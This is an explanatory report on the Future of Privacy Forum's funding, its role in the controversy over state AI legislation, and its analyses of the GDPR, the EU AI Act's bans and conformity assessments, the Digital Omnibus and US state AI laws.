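# The Future of Privacy Forum's analyses of AI law in the US, the EU and beyond

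## What is the Future of Privacy Forum, who pays for it, and how neutral is it?

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit think tank in Washington that studies the law and practice of personal data and, increasingly, of artificial intelligence. Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2008 and led its board until March 2024, when Alan Raul of the law firm Sidley Austin succeeded him. The chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, was previously chief privacy officer at DoubleClick, an advertising company that Google later bought, and then at AOL. FPF has more than 220 member organisations, and offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). It launched a Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2024.

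Much of what FPF writes is free to read, including two-page fact sheets on new statutes, long comparative reports, comments to regulators and testimony to legislatures. It also writes guides with companies. It worked on its best practices for AI in hiring with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, all of which develop hiring or employment software, and it produced a guide to the EU AI Act with OneTrust, which sells compliance software. Members also get closer tracking of bills and access to many meetings.

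FPF's work on AI law centres on a few legal texts. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, sets duties according to the risk of a system or use. The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018 and covers any AI system that handles such data. In the United States, Colorado enacted the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024, and FPF follows bills in other states. Also in May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. South Korea's parliament passed a framework law in December 2024 that supports the industry and sets duties for the makers and users of AI.

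### Members and money

Companies supply most of FPF's income, largely through membership. FPF's membership page lists four tiers, and each includes the benefits of the cheaper ones.

| Tier | Price | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter (start-ups and non-profits only) | $15,000 | Topic groups on AI, advertising, health data and other subjects; a monthly call on new developments |
| Advisory Board Member | $35,000 | A seat on the advisory board; a network for senior privacy executives; detailed tracking and analysis of legislation; training |
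| Chair's Council | $50,000 | A briefing for the member's staff and management; membership of one regional council |
| Guardian | $100,000 or more | Periodic consultation with FPF staff on internal programmes or product reviews; visits to brief management; strategic guidance from FPF's leaders on public policy |

A Guardian can therefore ask FPF for advice on a product while FPF publishes analysis of the law that governs it. Law firms and auditors face similar conflicts but, unlike think tanks, must follow professional rules about them.

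The advisory board is a fair guide to who pays, since a seat comes with the $35,000 tier. FPF's *Advisory Board* page lists people from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Canadian AI developer Cohere, alongside banks, carmakers, drug companies and retailers. Google has no one on the list, though it was a corporate supporter in 2021 and its head of privacy policy joined the founding council of FPF's AI centre in 2024. Many advisers come from outside business, including law professors such as Daniel Solove and Ryan Calo, and staff of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Knowledge, two advocacy groups that often oppose the companies. All advisers serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse FPF's positions.

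FPF took in $9.86 million in 2024 and spent $14.36 million, according to tax data in Grantable's *Fpf Education and Innovation Foundation* (the title is FPF's legal name). Earlier filings in ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* also show deficits for 2022 and 2023. Over the three years, FPF spent about $10 million more than it received, and its total assets fell from $10.5 million at the end of 2022 to $4.5 million at the end of 2024. This matters for its independence because an organisation with small reserves is less able to afford losing a large member.

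The 2024 report contains no accounts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2021 Annual Report* included draft accounts. Membership and contributions brought in $7.25 million of the $9.95 million total, or 73%, and grants and special projects brought in another $2.54 million. Some of the grant money is also linked to the industry. According to Granted AI's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, gave $1 million for general running costs in each of 2023 and 2024.

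Polonetsky has said that over 90% of FPF's funding comes from the private sector. That figure holds up for 2024, when government grants made up less than 5% of revenue, according to Impala's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation*, a compilation of non-profit data. Granted AI lists $12.6 million in federal awards to FPF, of which $9.75 million is from the State Department, $2.6 million from the National Science Foundation and about $210,000 from the Department of Energy. The total is more than FPF's revenue for a whole year, but agencies commit such sums for several years and pay them out as the work proceeds.

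How much comes from any single technology company is harder to establish. Daniel R. Stoller of Bloomberg Law made the best-known attempt, in a study of Google's and Facebook's funding of seven think tanks that work on privacy, including FPF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Brookings Institution. He put the total for all seven at $1.5 million over the 18 months to the end of 2018. An even split would have given each about $214,000, a significant but small share of FPF's income, which was $3.8 million in 2018 alone. Having some 220 members reduces the influence of any one of them, but not the influence of the interests they share.

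### What FPF means by neutral

FPF describes itself as independent, pragmatic and non-partisan. It called itself "centrist" in the 2021 report and a "public voice for balanced, technology-optimistic policy" in the 2024 one. FPF says on its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page that it "typically does not endorse specific legislative proposals or models".

This leaves room for many opinions. In December 2021 Stacey Gray, then FPF's director of legislative research, urged a Senate subcommittee to pass a comprehensive federal privacy law. In 2024 FPF sent comments on AI to at least five federal bodies, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Transportation. FPF's claim to neutrality is therefore narrow. It does not usually tell legislators how to vote on a bill, but it does have views on whether there should be a law and how to write it. FPF can maintain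 this distinction when it publishes a fact sheet, but doing so became much harder when it began bringing together the people who write bills.

### The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

Some state lawmakers had been working together on AI since 2022. In 2023 several of them asked FPF to serve as an independent, non-partisan facilitator, according to Tech Policy Press' *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*. The result was the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (MAP-WG). When the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced an expanded version on 21 October 2024, the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired an eleven-member steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official of California's privacy agency. Its members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Giovanni Capriglione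 of Texas, who both sponsored broad AI bills.

FPF set out rules to keep its role small. The steering committee chose the topics, and FPF helped it find speakers. Some sessions were open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not pass on what individuals had said, even to other FPF staff, and the group had no dealings with FPF's corporate members unless the committee invited one of them to speak. But this separation was incomplete, because Maroney also sat on the founding council of FPF's AI centre, with executives from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Workday.

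Besides learning about the technology, the lawmakers worked on legislation. On its page, FPF disclaimed any aim to advance specific policies but said that individual members might release model bills. In December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers. They wrote that state legislators had "come together to craft meaningful state-level AI laws" and promised draft model bills by early January. They added that no model bill would imply endorsement by the rest of the group.

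In late January 2025 the group invited EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy organisation, to discuss the draft Connecticut and Texas bills. EPIC asked for broad definitions and a right for individuals to sue. In describing what appears to be the same session, the Consumer Federation of America complained that the "vast majority" of those invited were industry representatives proposing ways to weaken the bills. It named Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the trade-union federation AFL-CIO among those who spoke for the other side.

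By then free-market critics had begun to attack FPF from the opposite direction. On 24 January Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, challenged Polonetsky on social media over FPF's part in the bills. Polonetsky answered that FPF was a "neutral facilitator". FPF's 2021 report lists Thierer as a member of its advisory board.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the fullest case on 13 February in *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He listed ten states where bills much like Colorado's were pending or on the way. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, often in identical language. FPF staff had written broadly supportive articles about the bills, and lawmakers had thanked the staff in public. Ball also showed that Virginia's bill had the same four exemptions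 from its high-risk rules as the EU AI Act, in the same order and in nearly the same words. They cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work for an assessment. He concluded that FPF's role was, in many ways, to help export European technology regulation to American states.

The comparison is good evidence that somebody borrowed from the AI Act, but much weaker evidence about who did. The legislators belonged to a network that had announced it would share drafts, so their bills would have matched no matter who wrote the first one. Ball allowed that it was "impossible to say who 'led'" their creation. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, was less careful. He wrote for Fox News (2025) that same month that non-profits like FPF were "busy drafting state bills" to preserve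 President Biden's agenda, and his only support was that the sponsors had connections to FPF. He also reported that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three budget years, and that FPF had removed a reference to Biden's executive order on AI from its website.

Polonetsky replied on 25 February, denying that FPF worked to bring European-style regulation to the states. He wrote that the federal money paid for training on cross-border data flows and for work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of analysing data without exposing it. FPF, he added, had never sought a grant for its work on state legislation. He also wrote, "We did not play any role in the Texas AI bill". Capriglione had written that bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. Polonetsky then said FPF would withdraw from the working group so that misperceptions about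 the group would not spread to FPF's wider mission.

The statement was itself political. Polonetsky agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work for the United States, and he wrote of American companies "winning against China". FPF took this position on whether America should copy the EU AI Act under pressure, although its work explaining the Act to its members for much of the previous year had not required it to take one.

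On 7 April, after the withdrawal, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, pursued the matter in a letter to Polonetsky about two grants that FPF had won in February 2024 from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. He asked FPF to provide, by 21 April, the names of its lobbyists and of everyone who had worked on the grants or with the group, lists of meetings, every web page it had changed since 5 November 2024, and a large amount of correspondence.

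Cruz's best-documented charge was that FPF had rewritten its web announcement of the grants. The original headline, which Cruz cited from an archived copy, was about advancing the "White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence". After President Trump revoked that order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, the headline referred to "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" instead, and the passages about equity were gone. The grants do pay for a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, and FPF's 2024 annual report credits both awards by number for that work, so the new wording is not false. But FPF had described the same project as a contribution to the previous president's agenda while he was in office, and stopped when Trump objected.

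Cruz offered much less evidence of a link between the grants and the state bills. "One wonders", he wrote, how far the federal money had influenced FPF's work in the states, but he cited no document that connected them. In a footnote, he referred to "several state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance" and named bills in Virginia, Texas and Colorado, but gave no source for the assistance. Only the Colorado bill had become law. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed his state's bill in March, and Capriglione had replaced the Texas bill on 14 March with a far narrower version, according to a news report excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*. The senator's press office went further than the footnote in a release, which the Benton Institute, a non-profit that follows communications policy, summarised as saying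 that FPF was a "key player" in the creation of the Texas bill.

Cruz's footnote and Polonetsky's denial cannot both be right as written. On authorship, the evidence favours Polonetsky, who named the organisation that had helped Capriglione, while Cruz offered no evidence to the contrary. But Polonetsky's denial of "any role" was too broad, because helping to run a forum where legislators work on a bill is a role, though far from drafting it. Capriglione sat on the steering committee of a group that FPF coordinated, and that group invited EPIC to discuss his bill a month before the denial. FPF also wrote in its 2024 report on state AI bills that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals".

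How FPF answered Cruz, whether the agencies kept paying the two grants, and who has convened the lawmakers since February 2025 all remain unclear.

### Corporate influence and enthusiasm for regulation

Consumer advocates worry that FPF will soften the law for its funders, while Cruz and Lonsdale see it as a lobby for regulation.

The bills from the working group give the first suspicion some support. They waived requirements for decisions that had "sufficient human review", and consumer groups feared that an employee who merely approved whatever the software proposed would be enough. The bills also weakened individuals' right to sue. Workday, which helped FPF write its hiring guide and had a seat on the AI centre's council, endorsed the group's efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its hiring tool. None of this proves that FPF asked for the exemptions. Legislators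 who want a bill to pass have their own reasons to accommodate employers, and under FPF's rules the lawmakers chose the speakers.

There is also some evidence for the second suspicion. FPF gave more than 200 legislators a place to coordinate, and those who used it mostly wanted to pass laws. A group working only to keep its funders free of obligations would be unlikely to do this. Ball said he was not claiming that the funders supported the bills. Lonsdale tried to connect the two suspicions with the old argument that large firms welcome rules because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, but he gave no evidence that FPF's members had reasoned this way.

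A simpler explanation is that FPF may reflect the interests of the chief privacy officers and compliance lawyers through whom companies join. Each new privacy or AI law makes their departments more important and FPF's tracking service more valuable to them, but they don't want laws their employers can't comply with. An organisation that answers to them would tend to favour regulation that is moderate, detailed and possible to document, which is close to what both sets of critics say they dislike. This is an inference from FPF's membership and services, and no one has shown that these interests determine what FPF writes.

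The evidence that FPF prefers uniform rules is more direct. Polonetsky defended the working group as a way to avoid a "patchwork of conflicting and discordant AI laws". Tatiana Rice, then FPF's deputy director for US legislation, told Fox News in October 2024 that businesses feared such a patchwork, and two of her colleagues made the same case about the Asia-Pacific in the *Korea IT Times*. Consumers can also gain from consistent rules, but the cost of inconsistent ones falls first on companies that operate in many places, as most of those on the advisory board do. A state that adopts stricter protections than its neighbours creates some of the divergence that FPF treats as a problem.

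## How does FPF read the EU AI Act alongside the GDPR?

Two years before the EU AI Act became law, FPF published a study of how European courts and regulators were applying the GDPR to automated decisions. In its later work on the AI Act, FPF repeats the study's warning that an organisation can comply with one rule on AI and still break another.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decision-making (ADM). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

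For FPF's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, which came out in May 2022, Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna collected more than 70 cases from 18 countries of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and the EU's own data protection supervisor. "Cases" is a loose word here. Nineteen are court rulings, and the rest are enforcement decisions, opinions and general guidance from data protection authorities, the regulators that enforce the GDPR. The authors sort them first by legal question, including whether Article 22 applies at all, and then by sector: employment, live facial recognition and credit scoring. Many of the disputes involve students, gig workers, borrowers or people claiming social benefits, according to the extract in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*

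Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if a decision is "solely" automated and its effects are serious enough. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (2022), Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's slides on the report, explains that a decision still counts as solely automated if a human merely approves the software's result. Courts and authorities ask whether that person has the power and competence to change the outcome, what training staff receive and how the chain of approval works. To judge the effects, they consider whether the decision draws on sensitive data, how long its consequences last and whether someone loses income because of it. The slides give the Dutch cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as examples.

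FPF calls this threshold high but adds that courts and authorities have often found that a system crossed it. Published decisions cannot show what share of all systems cross it, because they leave out systems that no one challenged.

The report is more useful on decisions that don't meet the threshold for Article 22. Courts and authorities in France and Sweden found facial recognition in schools unlawful without considering the article, because the schools had no lawful ground for it and it was disproportionate. The Dutch authority found that a government system for detecting benefit fraud breached the GDPR's principle of fairness because it took into account whether parents claiming childcare benefits had dual nationality. In nearly all the cases where authorities found automated decision-making unlawful, they went beyond fines and ordered changes, such as stopping the practice or deleting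 the data.

The research stops in April 2022, so it misses two relevant judgments of the EU Court of Justice. One of them, SCHUFA, was the first case on Article 22 of the GDPR to come before the Court, as Biber notes in *Between Humans and Machines* (2024). A German credit agency had calculated a score, a bank had refused the loan, and the agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. FPF's tests mainly concern the staff of the organisation that makes the final decision, but after SCHUFA the company that supplies the score may also be responsible for it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it. FPF had reported that data protection authorities already read it this way.

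The other judgment, Dun and Bradstreet Austria, answered two questions that FPF had listed as open in 2022: how much a company must reveal about the logic of a credit score, and whether it can refuse by citing trade secrets. Inside Privacy's *Automated decision-making* page dates the ruling to 27 February 2025. The Court held that the company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

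Compliance practitioners noticed the report. VentureBeat and the legal news service Global Data Review covered it, and the IAPP lists it in its resource centre. This attention is not evidence that a court or regulator has relied on it.

### The AI Act's red lines

In 2026 FPF turned to the practices that the AI Act bans outright, in an eight-part series of posts, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 originally banned eight practices:

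- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
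- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to deduce sensitive characteristics such as race or religion
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

FPF's main point is that Article 5 bans practices rather than the technology itself, so a facial recognition system can be lawful in one setting and banned in another. The series relies largely on non-binding guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025, and FPF's analysis is strongest where it checks those guidelines against the Act.

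The Commission's guidelines confirm that the bans in Article 5 cover general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many purposes. FPF writes that the guidelines "extend" the bans to these systems, but that overstates the change, because Article 5 already covered any "AI system" and the Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one kind of AI system. In practice, a provider must not release a general-purpose system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way.

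FPF has a better case on in-house development. The Act covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use, but excludes research and testing before that point. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless counts "in-house development" as putting into service. A company building a tool for its own staff therefore cannot tell whether the bans apply while it is still writing the software. The sensible reading is that the bans apply from the first real use, or from testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does not exempt.

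FPF also describes enforcement as scattered across regulators. Under the Irish plan published in February 2026, the Central Bank would police banned practices in financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission would police those in employment. The media regulator and the Data Protection Commission would handle certain others. In France, the data protection authority, the CNIL, enforces five of the eight bans, while the media and consumer regulators enforce those on manipulation and exploitation. A year after the bans took effect, FPF knew of no enforcement action under them anywhere.

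### Emotion recognition at work

FPF's sixth post covers the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions. The ban applies to selling, putting into service or using an AI system to infer emotions from biometric data in the workplace or in education, unless the purpose is medical or safety. Biometric data includes data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their voice. A bank therefore may not run software over recordings of its telephone staff to detect frustration in their voices if its aim is to check the quality of service, because that is not a safety purpose.

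The ban would not cover software that analysed the staff's written messages, or that detected only a raised voice or fatigue. If the software analysed only customers, it would be high-risk instead of banned, and the bank would have to make sure it did not also track employees. Calling the project burnout prevention would not exempt it, because the Commission reads the medical exception narrowly and does not extend it to general monitoring of stress. The ban also applies to job interviews, which count as part of the workplace.

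FPF finds a gap in the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Software that predicts from an employee's face that she is about to resign may therefore fall outside the ban. FPF's summary says intentions appear to be outside the ban, but later in the same post it says a wide range of them could fall within it. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both emotions and intentions.

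The other gap is in the definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, and the Commission applies that definition to the ban. FPF objects that this disregards recital 14 of the Act, which calls for reading the term "in the light of" the GDPR. The Commission has the stronger argument. A recital cannot add a condition that the article leaves out, and most software that detects emotions has no need to identify anyone, so using the GDPR's definition would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

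The example resembles a real case. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for analysing the emotions of customers and employees on calls, and ordered it to stop. The authority relied on the GDPR alone and stressed that employees are in a weak position to object, which is also the reasoning behind the AI Act's ban.

### When the GDPR allows what the AI Act bans

Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. FPF reads this as giving the GDPR priority, and asks which law prevails if a practice banned by the AI Act includes an automated decision that falls under an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR. For instance, an employer might argue that its staff had explicitly consented.

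The two laws do not seem to conflict here, because the bank can obey both by not using AI to infer its employees' emotions. The exceptions in Article 22 lift the GDPR's own restriction, but they neither require anyone to automate a decision nor exempt anyone from other laws. On this reading, "shall not affect" means that the AI Act cannot weaken the GDPR's duties or its regulators' powers, and an additional ban weakens neither. The exception for decisions authorised by law does not change this, since a member state cannot authorise what an EU regulation forbids.

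The closest official guidance supports this reading. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and covers the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Like the AI Act, the DSA leaves data protection law intact. It also bans advertising that profiles users with sensitive data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), final since September, confirm that this ban applies even where the platform has a valid legal basis and exception under the GDPR. The guidelines do not deal with the AI Act, but nothing suggests that the EDPB would reason differently about it.

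FPF proposed that the EDPB write dedicated guidelines on the two laws, but this work was already under way. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises EU institutions, announced that the EDPB and the Commission would issue joint guidelines later that year. In June the IAPP (2026) reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

FPF's worry is more persuasive as a point about enforcement. Data protection authorities have allowed some facial recognition and have treated faults in emotion recognition as fixable. An organisation that changed its system to satisfy one of them may now find the whole practice banned. In France it would at least deal with a single regulator, the CNIL, under both laws. In Ireland, under the plan FPF describes, the Workplace Relations Commission would apply the ban while the Data Protection Commission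 applied the GDPR to the same software.

### The conformity assessment guide

The EU AI Act classes most AI that worries legislators, such as tools that rank job applicants, as high-risk rather than banning it. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide FPF published with OneTrust, explains how to do this step by step.

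The developer first asks whether the Act covers the tool. It does if the software infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or similar output, and if the developer sells the tool in the EU or someone uses its output there. It does not matter where the developer is based.

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check. A system is also high-risk if its use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as employment. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but must document this conclusion and register the system. The Act has four such exemptions, which Dean Ball found copied into Virginia's bill.

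Serban and colleagues explain the exemptions but omit a rule that is important for reading the Act alongside the GDPR. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. Software that ranks applicants by their likely performance is profiling them, so its developer cannot use the exemptions.

The provider is normally responsible for the assessment. An employer that buys the tool takes over the provider's role if it puts its own name on the product, substantially modifies it, or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. The provider of a hiring tool does the assessment itself. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly handle regulated products and biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied official standards. The guide is confusing about systems for police and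 immigration authorities. Its text puts these systems under outside assessment, but its table puts them under self-assessment, which matches Article 43(2).

The provider must then show that the system meets seven requirements: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, clear information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity. If it does, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and attaches the CE marking, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system's performance, correct faults and report serious problems to the authorities. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system may keep learning within limits the provider planned and documented from the start.

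The GDPR has its own procedure, the data protection impact assessment. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, is responsible for it. Serban and colleagues point out that a provider who is also a controller may have to carry out both procedures. In the hiring example, the developer usually assesses the tool and the employer assesses its own use of it.

| | Conformity assessment (AI Act) | Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) |
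|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The provider | The controller, often the deployer |
| When | Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use | Before a use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk |
| What it examines | Whether the system meets seven fixed requirements | Whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and how it could harm people |
| Outside check | A notified body, in some cases | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains |
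| Result | A declaration and the CE marking | A documented assessment, with no certificate |

If the system handles personal data, the provider's declaration must also state that the system complies with the GDPR. This gives an employer only limited assurance, because the provider cannot vouch for what the employer later does with applicants' data. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some private deployers must carry out, is a closer equivalent to the GDPR's impact assessment. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, an overview for the IAPP, lists these two assessments among the points where the laws intersect.

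### The Digital Omnibus

The guide's deadlines for high-risk AI are out of date. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The guide lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but Annex III systems, including hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS confirms. For AI in regulated products, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies.

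The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay in its recitals. Technical standards and the national bodies that supervise the assessments were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also makes other parts of the guide out of date. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts. The Act also used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

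The Omnibus also added two bans, which AKOS dates to 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not release a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and will foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for that purpose.

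The new text is also relevant to FPF's question about which law prevails. The ban on intimate material does not apply if the person shown has given explicit consent, and the recitals refer to the GDPR for how to collect it. The ban on inferring emotions at work has no exception for consent. Legislators wrote a consent exception into one ban but not the other, which is another reason to doubt that consent under the GDPR could lift a ban on its own. A different provision of the AI Act lets organisations process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, to deployers of those systems and to other AI. Here too, legislators tied the permission to an existing exception in the GDPR rather than overriding it.

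FPF has said little about the Omnibus in the series. Early in 2026 it noted that the Commission's proposal did not change the bans, but that several governments and groups in the European Parliament wanted to extend them to intimate deepfakes and child abuse material. The bans were later extended to both. FPF took no position on the delay.

The other half of the package, which would amend the GDPR, was still going through the legislative process when Fazlioglu's overview was last updated on 28 October 2026. The Commission's original text would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If that passes, much of the case law that FPF's 2022 report covers on when a contract justifies automation will need to be reconsidered.

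## What does FPF find in US state AI laws?

The US has no general federal law on AI, so states have written most of the rules that companies must follow. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) reviewed the 2025 legislative sessions for FPF and found that states were moving away from broad laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024.

### Counting the bills

Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 1,033 AI bills in the same year. FPF's count is lower because FPF left out bills that mention AI only in passing, amend criminal law, or deal with subjects such as elections, housing, agriculture and public education. It included bills on government use of AI if they would probably bind the companies that sell to government.

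FPF considers bills on the excluded subjects less likely to create duties for companies, but some of them probably do. In Gluck and colleagues' supplement, 295 of the NCSL bills set obligations for industry, compared with about 160 of FPF's.

FPF sorts its bills into four categories by their main focus:

- **Use or context:** AI in sensitive settings such as health care, hiring or lending
- **Technology:** particular kinds of system, such as chatbots or the most powerful models
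- **Liability and accountability:** who answers for harm, what defences they have, and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision
- **Government use and strategy:** how public agencies buy and use AI

FPF reports that 20 of the 210 bills, or about 9%, became law, but it counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it. Nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision, and three of them, California's SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, are missing from FPF's later list of enacted laws, which leaves 17. The 210 also include about 50 bills with no obligations for industry, even though FPF left laws solely about government use out of the 20. Of the 160 or so bills that would bind companies, about 12% became law by FPF's count, or 11% without the three California bills.

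The rates for each category don't match the total either. FPF reports that 15% of use-based bills, 24% of technology bills and 26% of liability bills passed, which implies about 30 laws. Double counting explains most of the gap. The report's endnotes list nine, ten and eight laws under the three categories, or 27 entries for 20 laws, and Utah's law on mental health chatbots appears in all three. The supplement also lists draft regulations from California and New Jersey among the enacted use-based measures. Including them brings the count to 29 entries, but FPF does not say whether it calculated the rates this way.

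Democrats sponsored 75% of the bills introduced, but Republicans sponsored 41% of those enacted. The 41% includes laws on government use of AI, the subject of 43% of Republican bills and 27% of Democratic ones. Republicans sponsored six of the 17 laws that bind industry and Democrats sponsored ten; the other was part of New York's budget. The Republican share of these 17 laws is still larger than the Republican share of bills introduced, but the gap is smaller than in FPF's figures.

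FPF later extended the count to three years. *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) reports that 14 states enacted 27 laws between 2023 and 2025, and that Congress passed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. FPF's list of the laws, in *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), covers 15 states, includes a New York City law and a Delaware resolution, and gives an outdated start date for the Colorado AI Act. The list is convenient for finding laws, but a company should take its deadlines from the statutes.

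### From broad frameworks to disclosure

FPF's main conclusion holds despite these problems with the numbers. No state passed a new broad law on high-risk AI in 2025. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad bill, but the Senate narrowed it mainly to transparency, and it still failed. *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate*, by MultiState, another company that tracks state bills, describes the same loss of momentum and attributes it to White House pressure and legal challenges.

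Disclosure became the most common safeguard. Gluck and colleagues list eight enacted measures that require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with AI or subject to its decisions. Again, the count is too high, because two of the eight were draft regulations and another was SB 7.

The content of these notices also varies widely. Utah requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI. New Jersey's draft privacy regulations would make a company disclose what data it uses for profiling, what decisions follow, whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy or bias, and how to opt out. FPF compares this trend to the "notice and choice" approach in privacy law, which critics have long faulted for leaving individuals to protect themselves. FPF leaves open whether AI notices will have the same weakness.

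The new laws are narrower, but some still impose substantial requirements. Illinois bars licensed therapists from using AI for anything beyond defined support tasks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they affect very few companies.

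FPF also finds it ironic that Republican-led Texas and Montana passed restrictions on government use of AI that resemble the EU AI Act's list of banned practices, given the campaign against "EU-style" regulation.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Other states declined to copy the Colorado AI Act of 2024, a broad law that aimed to prevent discrimination when AI is used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on innovation. Business groups objected to the cost for small companies, while labour, consumer and civil rights groups defended it. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments and postponed its start from February to June 2026.

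Polis then convened a working group. Weeks after the group published its proposals, Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 189, which adopted most of them, according to a comparison the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) wrote for its members. Rodriguez, a member of the MAP-WG steering committee, had also sponsored the 2024 Act. Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026), although FPF gives the date as 15 May.

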